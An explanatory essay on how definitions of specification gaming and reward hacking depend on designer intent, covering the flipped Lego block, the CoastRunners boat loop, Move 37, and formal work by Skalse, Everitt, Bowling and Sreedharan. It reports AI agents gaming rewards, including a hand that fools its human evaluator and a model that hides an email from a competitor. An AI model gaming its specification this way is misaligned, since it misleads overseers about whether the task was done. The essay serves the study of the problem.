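# Designer intent as the standard for what counts as specification gaming

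## How standard definitions of specification gaming refer to intent

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does what its task literally specifies without producing the outcome its designer intended. The standard wording comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020), which compares the behaviour to a student copying a classmate's homework and getting the answers right without learning the material.

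"Specification" here covers everything that defines a system's task: the reward function or instruction, the training environment and the scoring method. When the specification is a reward function, researchers often say "reward hacking" instead of "specification gaming", and many use the two terms interchangeably.

A system that games its specification satisfies it as literally written, so calling the behaviour gaming requires some other standard to judge it by. In nearly every definition, that standard is the intent of the designer, meaning the person or group that wrote the specification. The meaning of "intent" is much less settled than these definitions make it look, and so is the question of whether anyone can state a designer's intent precisely.

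### The flipped block and the boat race

The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, for instance a particular arrangement of a robot arm and two bricks. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The reward function R fixes that number for every pair of state and action. A policy, usually written π, is the rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

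J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else about the task enters this quantity. If the designer also cares about scratches on the table, and R has no term for scratches, a policy that ruins the table can score exactly as well as one that leaves it clean.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The agent learned nothing from the obvious reward function, which gives 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, because random movements almost never end in a stack. So the team added rewards for partial progress, known as reward shaping: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping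 it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table. They described this height in their table of rewards as one that "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

At some point in the design work, the team calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the block, and the agent learned to flip the block over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, who made the case famous, the agent received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face while it was not touching the block. Turning the red block upside down puts that face on top and is easy, whereas picking the block up and placing it on the blue one is difficult. The first account describes a reward for grasping and the second a reward that applies when the agent is not touching the block, but in both, the reward depended on the height of one point on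 the block, and there was an easy way to raise that point.

Popov and colleagues list the flip among several "unexpected failure cases". In another, the agent did not stack the brick, because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

The boat race has the same structure. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the route. They assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

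### Four wordings and their reference standards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid-shaped test worlds for such problems, including a copy of the boat race. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a recent definition. The study tested language models in eight settings and found that every model gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of them. The table compares the wording of these definitions with that of Krakovna and colleagues.

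| Source | Wording | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | A solution that "formally maximizes" the objective "but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent" | The designer's informal intent |
| Leike and colleagues | The agent "exploits an unintended loophole in the reward specification, to get more reward than deserved" | The reward the behaviour deserves |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" | The intended outcome |
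| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | An action "unintended by a model's developers or users" that scores highly on an evaluation function | The intentions of developers or users |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) treats a reward function as an attempt to capture the designer's "informal" intent. Gaming occurs where the reward function fails to capture that intent. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which could simply close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. Because the intent is informal, identifying gaming means comparing a formula with what the designer had in mind.

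"More reward than deserved" seems to express a different idea, because it requires a second scale to measure what a behaviour deserves. In the grid version of the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can sail round the track or step back and forth over a single arrow tile, and both policies earn the same total. Stepping back and forth therefore earns more than it deserves, though no more than sailing round the track. Leike and colleagues measure what a behaviour deserves with a performance function R* that the agent never observes. In the boat race, R* is clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion over 100 steps, so stepping back and forth scores roughly zero.

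R* makes the definition exact, but only because the researchers wrote R* themselves, separately for each test world. In real cases, they say, the designer's wishes would define R* only implicitly, and neither the agent nor the designer would have access to it. (Joar Skalse and colleagues later built a formal definition of reward hacking on the same pairing of a written reward with a true one.)

Krakovna and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the designer's intent in general to an intended *outcome*. But their post also refers to the "desired outcome", to what the designer "actually cares about" and to the designer's preferences, as if these were all the same thing. A designer may care a good deal that the robot's arm survives the attempt without ever having formed an intention about the arm. The 2026 paper similarly describes gaming as "undesired" action in its introduction and as "unintended"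 action in its formal definition two pages later.

The 2026 definition also refers to the user. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues study finished models performing tasks rather than agents in training, and these models get their tasks from people who had no part in building them.

### Move 37 and the spectrum of unexpected solutions

Unexpectedness alone doesn't make a solution specification gaming. In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made a widely admired move in the second game of a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces the recollections of David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team. The move, number 37, was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the human operator had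 misplaced the stone.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. According to Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*, about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him it was creative.

People commonly cite the flipped block as a warning and Move 37 as a triumph. Yet both surprised the people who built the systems, departed from what a competent human would have done, and came from a process that searches for whatever scores best. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

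Krakovna and colleagues draw this contrast and trace it to the correctness of the specification. AlphaGo's objective was to win, which is what its designers wanted, so an inventive way of maximising the objective also served their intent. The Lego agent's objective was the height of a block's face, but its designers wanted a stack. Krakovna and colleagues add that someone who only wants to measure the strength of a learning algorithm may count the flip as a success too. They concede that solutions like these lie on a spectrum and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Their diagram places the flipped block at the low end of specification correctness and Move 37 at the high end.

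The concession matters even though these two cases are easy to tell apart. A specification is correct if it matches what the designer wanted, so one has to know what the designer wanted before placing anything on the spectrum. The explanation is right but incomplete, because it relies on the designer's intent without defining it.

The difficulty is clearer in intermediate cases. In another of the grid worlds built by Leike and colleagues, the agent's job is to water tomatoes, and it earns reward for the number of tomatoes that *look* watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, it can no longer see any dry tomatoes, so it collects the maximum reward while the plants dry out. The designers had not planned for this use of the bucket. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. The designers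 might not have planned for the sprinkler either, but they would have welcomed it. The difference therefore has to lie in what the designers wanted, which still needs to be defined.

### What "intended" leaves open

The standard definitions leave at least four matters undecided, starting with whose intent counts. In the Lego example, the team that wrote the reward also wanted the bricks stacked, so the answer is easy. The boat race involves more people. The makers of CoastRunners laid out the targets and set the points, and OpenAI adopted the score as a benchmark, assuming that it would track the race. Clark and Amodei appeal to a third standard, the goal "as understood by most humans". All three agree that a boat should finish the course. Agreement is less certain in one of the settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where a model works as an email assistant and one of the user's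 messages is from a colleague who recommends a better assistant. The researchers count it as gaming if the model hides that message more often than a matching message about a Slack assistant. The user would surely want to see the message, but a company that sells the assistant might be content for it to stay hidden, and the phrase "developers or users" provides no rule for resolving that conflict.

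It also matters when an intention was formed. Before training, the Lego team wanted one brick on top of the other, but it is unclear whether they also intended the brick to be the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues can easily list the missing conditions, which are that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. But they wrote the list after the flip. Those conditions may have been part of the intent all along, or the flip may have given someone a reason to form them. Move 37 raises the same problem for a welcome surprise, since by Silver's account humans had neither known nor anticipated the idea. If only explicit intentions formed in advance count, there were none about either surprise, but if later reactions count as well, a designer can decide whether a result was specification gaming after seeing it.

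Whether a behavior counts as specification gaming can also depend on the method used. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If its designer wanted travel, it succeeded, and it failed only if walking was itself part of the goal. The word "outcome" can cover this case only if the outcome includes the method. But including the method could make AlphaGo's play count as gaming, because it broke a convention that Go players learn in childhood, after training that began with the games of human experts. Nobody supposes that DeepMind intended it to win only in the human style. Instructions in ordinary language rarely settle which methods are intended because, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out, they tell an agent what to do without listing every action that it may or may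 not take.

Finally, the relevant intent may be the one a designer actually has or one the designer would have under better conditions. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained from human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the evaluator thought it was holding the object. The evaluator judged the behaviour favourably, so the objection to it rests on the judgement the same person would have made from a better angle. Amodei and colleagues use a similar idealised standard when, under a different heading, they imagine an agent whose objective is how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. The conditions matter just as much for Move 37, which commentators first thought was a mistake but had reason to see differently a hundred moves later.

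Each proposal in the following sections is an attempt to define "intended" precisely, and the flipped block and Move 37 are test cases for all of them. A proposal should classify the flipped block as gaming and Move 37 as not gaming, for reasons that don't depend on already knowing which outcome people liked.

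## Intent as a true reward function

The most direct way to make "intended" precise is to express the designer's intent as a second reward function. The agent trains on the proxy reward, which is the function the designer actually wrote. The true reward expresses exactly what the designer wants, whether or not anyone writes it down. Leike and colleagues wrote a true reward by hand for each of their grid worlds. Applying this definition generally means assuming that a true reward exists for every task.

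Treating the designer's intent as a true reward function lets researchers prove things about specification gaming. It is hard to check whether a designer intended a behavior, but researchers can compare the proxy and true rewards of two policies and work out for which proxies one policy could earn more proxy reward but less true reward than the other. The results hold for whole classes of environments, whereas a case study covers a single system, such as a boat or a robot arm.

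Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues gave an early version of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. In most states the function changes nothing. In the boat race, it raises the observed reward in the lagoon where the agent circles, while the true reward there is 0. The model also covers a household robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. The model takes intent as an input, since the true reward in the boat race might be the boat's final position or its finishing time, "depending on the designers' intentions".

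### A test for two reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the pairing into a definition. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, and the policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of its entries:

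J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the designer writes the proxy [1, 1, 0], which omits the kitchen. These two are unhackable, because no choice of rooms that earns more than another under the proxy earns less under the true reward. For example, cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning only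 the kitchen under the proxy, 1 to 0, but under the true reward they tie at 1 each.

Now suppose the designer asks for only the attic to be cleaned, using the proxy [1, 0, 0]. Under the proxy, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. Under the true reward, the scores are 1 and 2. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair because they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders.

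Ignoring differences between rooms can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy values each at 1. There is no reversal. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), while the proxy still gives those two rooms 2 points and the kitchen 1. Skalse and colleagues conclude that leaving details out is safe only if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains.

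### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Some of the robot's proxies are safe only because it has just eight choices. Suppose that it may also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, with probability one half, and another always cleans only the kitchen. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0] they score 0.5 and 0, while under the true reward they score 0.5 and 1. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy becomes hackable once random policies are allowed.

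The same thing happens in the grid version of the boat race. Stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns exactly as much proxy reward as sailing round the track. A boat that sails round but occasionally wastes a step earns slightly less proxy reward than one that steps back and forth, even though it earns far more true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. They call a reward function trivial if every policy gets the same total from it, and they call two reward functions equivalent if both put all policies in the same order. Take the set of all stationary policies, meaning those that choose an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. Over that set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. An unhackable pair is therefore either equivalent or has a trivial member. (The theorem often circulates in a shorter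 form. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), for instance, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. That leaves out the equivalent pairs, such as a reward function and the same function with every number doubled.)

The reason is that J is a weighted sum of a policy's occupancies. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, then all the policies with the same total reward lie on a flat surface. A policy that one can change slightly in any direction lies on one such surface for the proxy and another for the true reward. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the nearby policies into four wedges, and every policy in one of those wedges has more proxy reward and less true reward than the starting point, which is a reversal. The two rewards avoid this only if the surfaces coincide and both rewards rise on the same side. Since the surfaces are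 flat and keep the same tilt everywhere, the two rewards must then rank every other pair of policies the same way too.

Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for a small change in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem as a special case of a broader result that also covers agents that plan with a wrong model of how their environment works.

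For any finite set of policies and any reward function R₁, Skalse and colleagues show that there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns R₁ into its own negative. Every ranking of the policies has to flip along the way, and there is a tie just before the first one flips. R₂ is the reward function at that tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the first tie makes them equal, so R₂ is trivial. In a finite environment the deterministic policies form a finite set, so safe proxies for them exist, though a designer may not have written one.

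A hackable proxy reward also may never be hacked, because a training run may not come near the two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed another, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict.

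### Which reward is the intended one

The definition is symmetric, which its inventors call counter-intuitive. Swapping R₁ and R₂ does not change which pairs of policies count as reversals. In the cleaning robot example, suppose the two reward functions are [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0]. If the owner wants the whole house clean, the robot that cleans only the attic has gone wrong. If the owner is expecting a guest in the attic and cares only about that room, and [1, 1, 1] is the careless proxy, then the robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen has gone wrong. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so someone has to supply the information about which function is intended from outside it.

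Skalse and colleagues worry about the symmetry because a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward is much less alarming than the reverse, and an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They consider looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy reward rises, but find that this gives an equivalent definition. They also define a one-way relation, simplification, in which the second reward can differ from the first only by turning strict rankings into ties. This identifies the coarser of two rewards, but not necessarily the one the designer intended, since people can intend the coarser one. For example, an owner may ask for two clean rooms and not mind about the third.

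The agent also cannot learn from its experience which rewards are corrupt, as Everitt and colleagues prove. Any true reward function can be replaced by its reverse, which is 1 minus the original in every state, and the corruption function adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. Over t steps, an agent's true totals under the two versions add up to t, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. If every true reward and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot in the shower cannot tell whether the shower reading is corrupt or whether the reward for baking cakes is. It needs a further assumption, such as that the readings in certain states are sound.

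The labelling problem becomes more pressing when researchers apply the pairing to ordinary users. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats the prompt as the proxy and the user's "latent intent" as the true reward. That intent includes requirements the user never stated, constraints they took for granted and alternatives they rejected without leaving a record. This is a fair description of what people have in mind, but the theorem applies to two functions that assign numbers to the same states and actions, and neither a prompt nor a state of mind comes in that form.

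### Whether intent fits into a reward function

A number in a reward function, such as 7, means little by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that rewards get their meaning from a preference between policies, much as sentences get theirs from what they describe. Two reward functions can differ and still express the same goal, or look alike and express different goals. A runner who rewards herself for each improvement on yesterday's time, with no penalty for getting slower, earns the most reward by repeatedly improving and slipping back. On this account, a true reward is a notation for the designer's preferences, so assuming that one exists means assuming something about those preferences.

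*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received step by step. The paper considers preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A reward function that depends only on the latest step can represent such preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. The result also covers a designer who sets a goal for a separate agent and judges by observations that the agent may not have.

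Four of the axioms are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for rational choice under risk. Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared, and transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Under independence, a preference for A over B must hold when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, placing the same step in front of two histories may change the preference between them only by scaling its strength by a factor fixed for that step.

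Completeness demands a lot of a designer, who must either prefer one of any two outcomes or judge them equally good. Having no view doesn't count as judging them equal. The Lego team may have had no view about upside-down bricks before the agent flipped one, but a true reward function would still have to assign those outcomes a value. Assuming that a true reward function exists therefore means assuming that the designer's intent already covers cases nobody thought about.

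Independence fails for an ordinary kind of intent, a goal with a limit attached. Bowling and colleagues show this in a small environment with two actions. The same failure occurs when a designer wants a robot arm to stack as many bricks per hour as possible while breaking no more than one per hour on average. Method A stacks 60 bricks per hour and breaks 1, while method B stacks 100 and breaks 2. The designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If each method is mixed half and half with switching the arm off, the mixture with A stacks 30 and breaks 0.5, while the mixture with B stacks 50 and breaks 1. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with B. No reward function reproduces this reversal.

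The fifth axiom rules out goals in which the right action in one situation depends on what the agent does in another. Suppose red and blue bricks arrive in turn, and the designer wants each colour on its own shelf but doesn't care which shelf is which. There are two good policies (red left and blue right, or the reverse) and two bad ones, which put everything on one shelf. A reward that depends only on the current brick and the chosen shelf can't rank both good policies above both bad ones, because the total rewards of the two good policies add up to the same number as those of the two bad ones.

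Including the positions of earlier bricks in the agent's state solves this second problem. More generally, the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far, although perhaps no real observer could compute it. The goal with a limit can't be fixed this way, because it breaks one of those four axioms.

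Decades of psychology research show that people's choices often violate the classic axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from acting on it, and that their result concerns goals that someone can state rationally. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it leaves open how many of a designer's intentions can be stated that way. Abel and Ho regard the choice of axioms for goals as an open question. The next section discusses a proof that a designer's expectations may fit no single true reward.

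### When a difference between the two rewards matters

Even where the specified score and the human objective can both be written as functions, a difference between them need not be a fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if the specified score is always a positive multiple of the human objective plus a constant, the two can differ in value and still favour the same policies. They instead propose fixing the set of acceptable policies and checking whether any policy with the highest specified score falls outside it. If one does, the specification has a possible defect, though safeguards may still keep the system from acting on it.

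This test and the test of Skalse and colleagues give different results for the cleaning robot. The table shows the results of both for the four examples above, assuming that only a fully clean house is acceptable.

| True reward | Proxy | Is there a reversal among the eight choices? | Choices with the highest proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | Attic and bedroom, with or without the kitchen |
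| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Attic, with or without the other rooms |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | All three rooms |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | All three rooms |

In the first row, the pair is unhackable, yet the robot can get the maximum proxy reward and leave the kitchen dirty, which is specification gaming by the standard definition. In the last row, the pair is hackable, but a robot that maximises the proxy cleans the whole house. Hackability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad result from an agent that finds the best policy.

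Sienicki and Sienicki also give a condition under which a gap between the specified and intended scores stays harmless. If the two scores, put on a common scale, differ by at most ε for every available policy, then the policy with the highest specified score falls short of the best intended score by at most 2ε. This is because its specified score may be up to ε too high, and that of the policy with the best intended score up to ε too low. The condition must hold for every available policy, but a proxy can be accurate on all the behaviour anyone has tested and far off on the behaviour that training finds. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar bound on the difference between true and observed reward and set it aside because all of their examples violated it.

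### The flipped block and Move 37 with a true reward

For the flipped block, a natural true reward is 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. Flipping the block collects the grasping reward but never produces a stack. A clumsy policy that usually does nothing and completes a stack once in a thousand attempts earns less of the written reward than flipping does, but more of the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Looking only at the policy with the highest written reward might have missed this. If the faulty version still gave 1 for a stack, as in the published table of rewards, stacking may well have been the best policy available, and flipping was merely easier to find. Skalse and colleagues compare all pairs of policies because nobody can count on a learning agent to reach the optimum.

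AlphaGo's true reward and its objective were the same function, which gave 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two therefore never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, so nothing AlphaGo might play counts as hacking. Nobody had to foresee Move 37 for this to hold, because a reward for winning gives a value to every possible game, including games that no human would have played. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that a strategy may surprise a system's designers and still meet their requirements.

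Both verdicts are right, and they don't depend on how anyone reacted afterwards. The rules of Go settled what winning is long before the match, and the Lego team had tried the plain reward for a finished stack before it added the others. But the verdicts are only as reliable as this evidence, which comes from outside the definition. Someone could write a true reward for Go that also gave points for playing as professionals do. AlphaGo's objective would then be hackable, Move 37 would be a candidate for a hack, and nothing in the definition would rule out that reward. The Lego case has a milder version of this problem, because "a finished stack" doesn't settle whether a brick stacked upside down counts. The flip is a hack whether or not the true reward allows upside-down bricks, but the definition gives no way to choose between those two rewards.

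## Intent as what the designer expects the system to do

The definitions in the previous section can't be applied without a true reward function. Another approach starts with what the designer believed while writing the reward. The designer pictures the task, predicts how the system will behave under a reward function, and chooses that function if the predicted behaviour looks acceptable. The reward function has failed if the system then does something the designer would not have accepted.

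In *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024) formalized this idea in a framework called Expectation Alignment. They argue that earlier methods for handling faulty reward functions relied on an unstated definition of what makes one faulty.

### From expectations to a faulty reward function

The framework uses two models of the same task. The designer's model, Dᴴ, contains the designer's beliefs about which actions the system can take and what each action leads to. The system's model, Dᴿ, contains what the actions actually lead to. Both models have the same states and starting point.

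The designer's expectations form a set of conditions, the expectation set E. Each condition consists of a group of states, a comparison sign and a number k between 0 and 1, and constrains how often the system visits those states. These frequencies are calculated by summing the policy's occupancy measure over actions. For example, ({s}, =, 0) means that the system must never enter state s, and ({s}, >, 0) means that it must visit s with a frequency above zero. Because the frequencies depend on where actions lead, the same policy can satisfy a condition in Dᴴ and violate it in Dᴿ.

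A planning function, Pᴴ, represents the designer's predictions. Given a model of the task and a reward function, it returns the policies that the designer thinks the system might choose. Two definitions follow:

- A reward function R is *human-sufficient* if every policy in Pᴴ(Dᴴ, R) satisfies every condition in E, judged in Dᴴ (Definition 4).
- A human-sufficient R is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for R in Dᴿ violates at least one condition in E, judged in Dᴿ (Definition 5).

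A designer can therefore accept a bad reward function because of a false belief about the task, a wrong prediction about which policy the system will choose, or a mistake in working out whether a policy meets the conditions. The Lego team seem to have had a false belief about the task, since they thought a brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it. But Sreedharan and Mechergui leave out errors in writing down the reward, such as bugs in its code, so their account would not cover this famous case if the wrong reference point on the block was a programming slip.

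### The two switches

Theorem 1 states that a designer's beliefs can be wrong in a way that makes every human-sufficient reward function misspecified. An example with two switches shows how this can happen.

A robot faces two switches. The right switch leads to a safe state and the left to a disaster, and the task ends in either case. The designer expects the robot to reach the safe state and never the disaster, but mistakenly believes that the left switch is the safe one. Rewards attach to actions, and the robot takes no action once the task has ended, so the reward function contains only two numbers, R(left) and R(right).

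The designer will accept the function only if R(left) is higher than R(right), or if the two are equal and the designer trusts the robot to break the tie in favour of the left switch. The robot is sure to behave correctly only if R(right) is higher than R(left). No pair of numbers meets both requirements.

The proof sketch of Theorem 1 has the same structure. The designer wants the robot to visit at least one state in some group. In the designer's model, part of the group is safe, and visiting the rest may make the robot slip into a state it should avoid. In the actual task, the safe and unsafe parts are swapped. The reward function would have to favour one part of the group to satisfy the designer and the other part to produce the right behaviour.

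Sreedharan and Mechergui conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward function. The reward that the designer wrote produces exactly the desired behaviour in the designer's own model, so to the designer it is already the true reward. Someone who knew how the switches worked would write a different function, and the designer would reject it, expecting it to lead to disaster. The designer's expectations don't have this problem, because "reach the safe state and avoid the disaster" means the same thing in both models. The conclusion is also an argument against methods that look for one reward function to fit both models, including inverse reward design, which the next section covers.

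The example does not fully support this conclusion, because it depends on what a reward is allowed to refer to. A reward of 1 for *being* in the safe state would satisfy the designer and also make the robot press the correct switch. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes this approach. It still represents the designer's preferences by a reward function, but over outcomes, and a separate description of the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. On that view, the designer has the right reward but is wrong about the environment.

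Rewarding states does not remove every such case. Suppose a robot should inspect two rooms, A and B, connected by a one-way door. Each room gives a fixed reward per step. The designer believes the robot enters through A and the door leads to B. B's reward must then be at least as high as A's, or the robot will stay in A. If the robot actually enters through B and the door leads to A, A's reward must be higher than B's. No pair of rewards meets both conditions, but the conflict disappears if the state includes which rooms the robot has visited.

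Theorem 1 therefore shows that there may be no single reward function that fits both models *in the terms the designer uses to write rewards*. There may be one in richer terms, but choosing the right terms requires knowing which beliefs are mistaken.

### Recovering the expectations by asking

Sreedharan and Mechergui also built an algorithm that infers the expectations behind a written reward. It handles only expectations about which states the system must never enter and which it must reach. It assumes that the system has access to the designer's model and that the designer expects the system to behave optimally.

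Under these assumptions, the written reward rules out some expectations. If a policy that is optimal in the designer's model enters a state, the designer can't have forbidden that state, because then the reward would not have been human-sufficient. If an optimal policy skips a state, the designer can't have required that state. The algorithm therefore treats every state that no optimal policy enters as possibly forbidden, and every state that all of them enter as possibly required. It then looks for a policy that meets all of these constraints in the actual task. If it finds none, it asks the designer about the states causing the conflict ("do I need to avoid s?") and tries again.

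The tests used five types of grid world, from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 squares, in which the designer's model contained an error, such as omitting a moving walkway. Depending on the grid, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took up to about 225 seconds. Any policy it returns is guaranteed to meet the expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

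These results show that the search is practical in small worlds. They do not show that it works with people, because the researchers gave the algorithm the designer's model and used a program that knew the correct answers to reply to its questions.

### Expecting and wanting

If intent consists of the designer's beliefs about what the system will do, the designer can record those beliefs before training and compare them with what the system does. This would stop designers from deciding what they had intended after seeing the result. But a designer can expect a system to do something without wanting it to.

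A designer who has read about the boat race and trains the same kind of agent on the same score will expect the boat to circle in the lagoon. If the designer's intent were the same as their prediction, circling would fulfil it and would not be specification gaming. Conversely, a team can want a robot arm to stack bricks while doubting that it ever will.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between intending and predicting with a shopper who carries a shopping list and a detective who follows him and lists what is in his basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that when the list and the basket don't match, the shopper corrects the basket and the detective corrects the list. A designer who intends a result is like the shopper, and one who only predicts it is like the detective. It made sense to correct the reward function after the flipped block, but to correct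 people's ideas about good Go after Move 37.

Some philosophers identify intending with a form of believing. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending always comes with such a belief, but that the belief is no part of the intending. Neither view supports the idea that intent is a prediction about a system, because both concern people's beliefs about their own actions, while a designer's belief about which move AlphaGo will play is about the behaviour of something else.

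The word "expect" obscures the difference because it can refer to what will happen or what should happen. In *The consumer's expectation formation process over time*, Licata (2008) surveyed consumers and found that their expectations of what a service *will* be like were lower than their expectations of what it *should* be like. Sreedharan and Mechergui mostly use the second meaning. They describe the expected outcome as one that the user hopes for, and their examples of conditions are states that the user wants the robot to visit or avoid. The predictions are in Dᴴ and Pᴴ, while the expectation set, the standard for judging behaviour, lists what the user wants.

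Research on language models uses "expect" in the same way. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) evaluates agents on requirements that users "expect but never explicitly state". In one example, a user asks a phone assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may need calls from emergency contacts to get through. The user may not have made any prediction about those calls.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist whose expectations and wants only partly overlap. The tourist asks for a route to an art museum, doesn't know that the city has a metro, and so expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. The tourist mentions neither because both seem unavoidable. The tourist may want to see the centre, or may be pleased to take the metro instead. Tulli and colleagues treat the places that the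 user thinks every route must pass through as candidates for unstated goals, and the system has to ask which of them the user wants. In their simulations on 4 by 4 grids, choosing the questions carefully reduced their number by 22 to 41 percent compared with asking about every candidate. They have not yet tested the method with people.

### Whether a designer can state expectations in advance

A list of what designers want would help if they could write it before training, but Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that asking for the complete list is "bound to fail". Someone who asks a robot for a cup of tea would never remember to specify that it should contain water, because they can't imagine tea without it. They could answer, though, if the robot asked whether they would mind tea made without water. People can recognise a requirement they would not have listed, but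 a questioner has to think of the case before they can check the expectation in advance.

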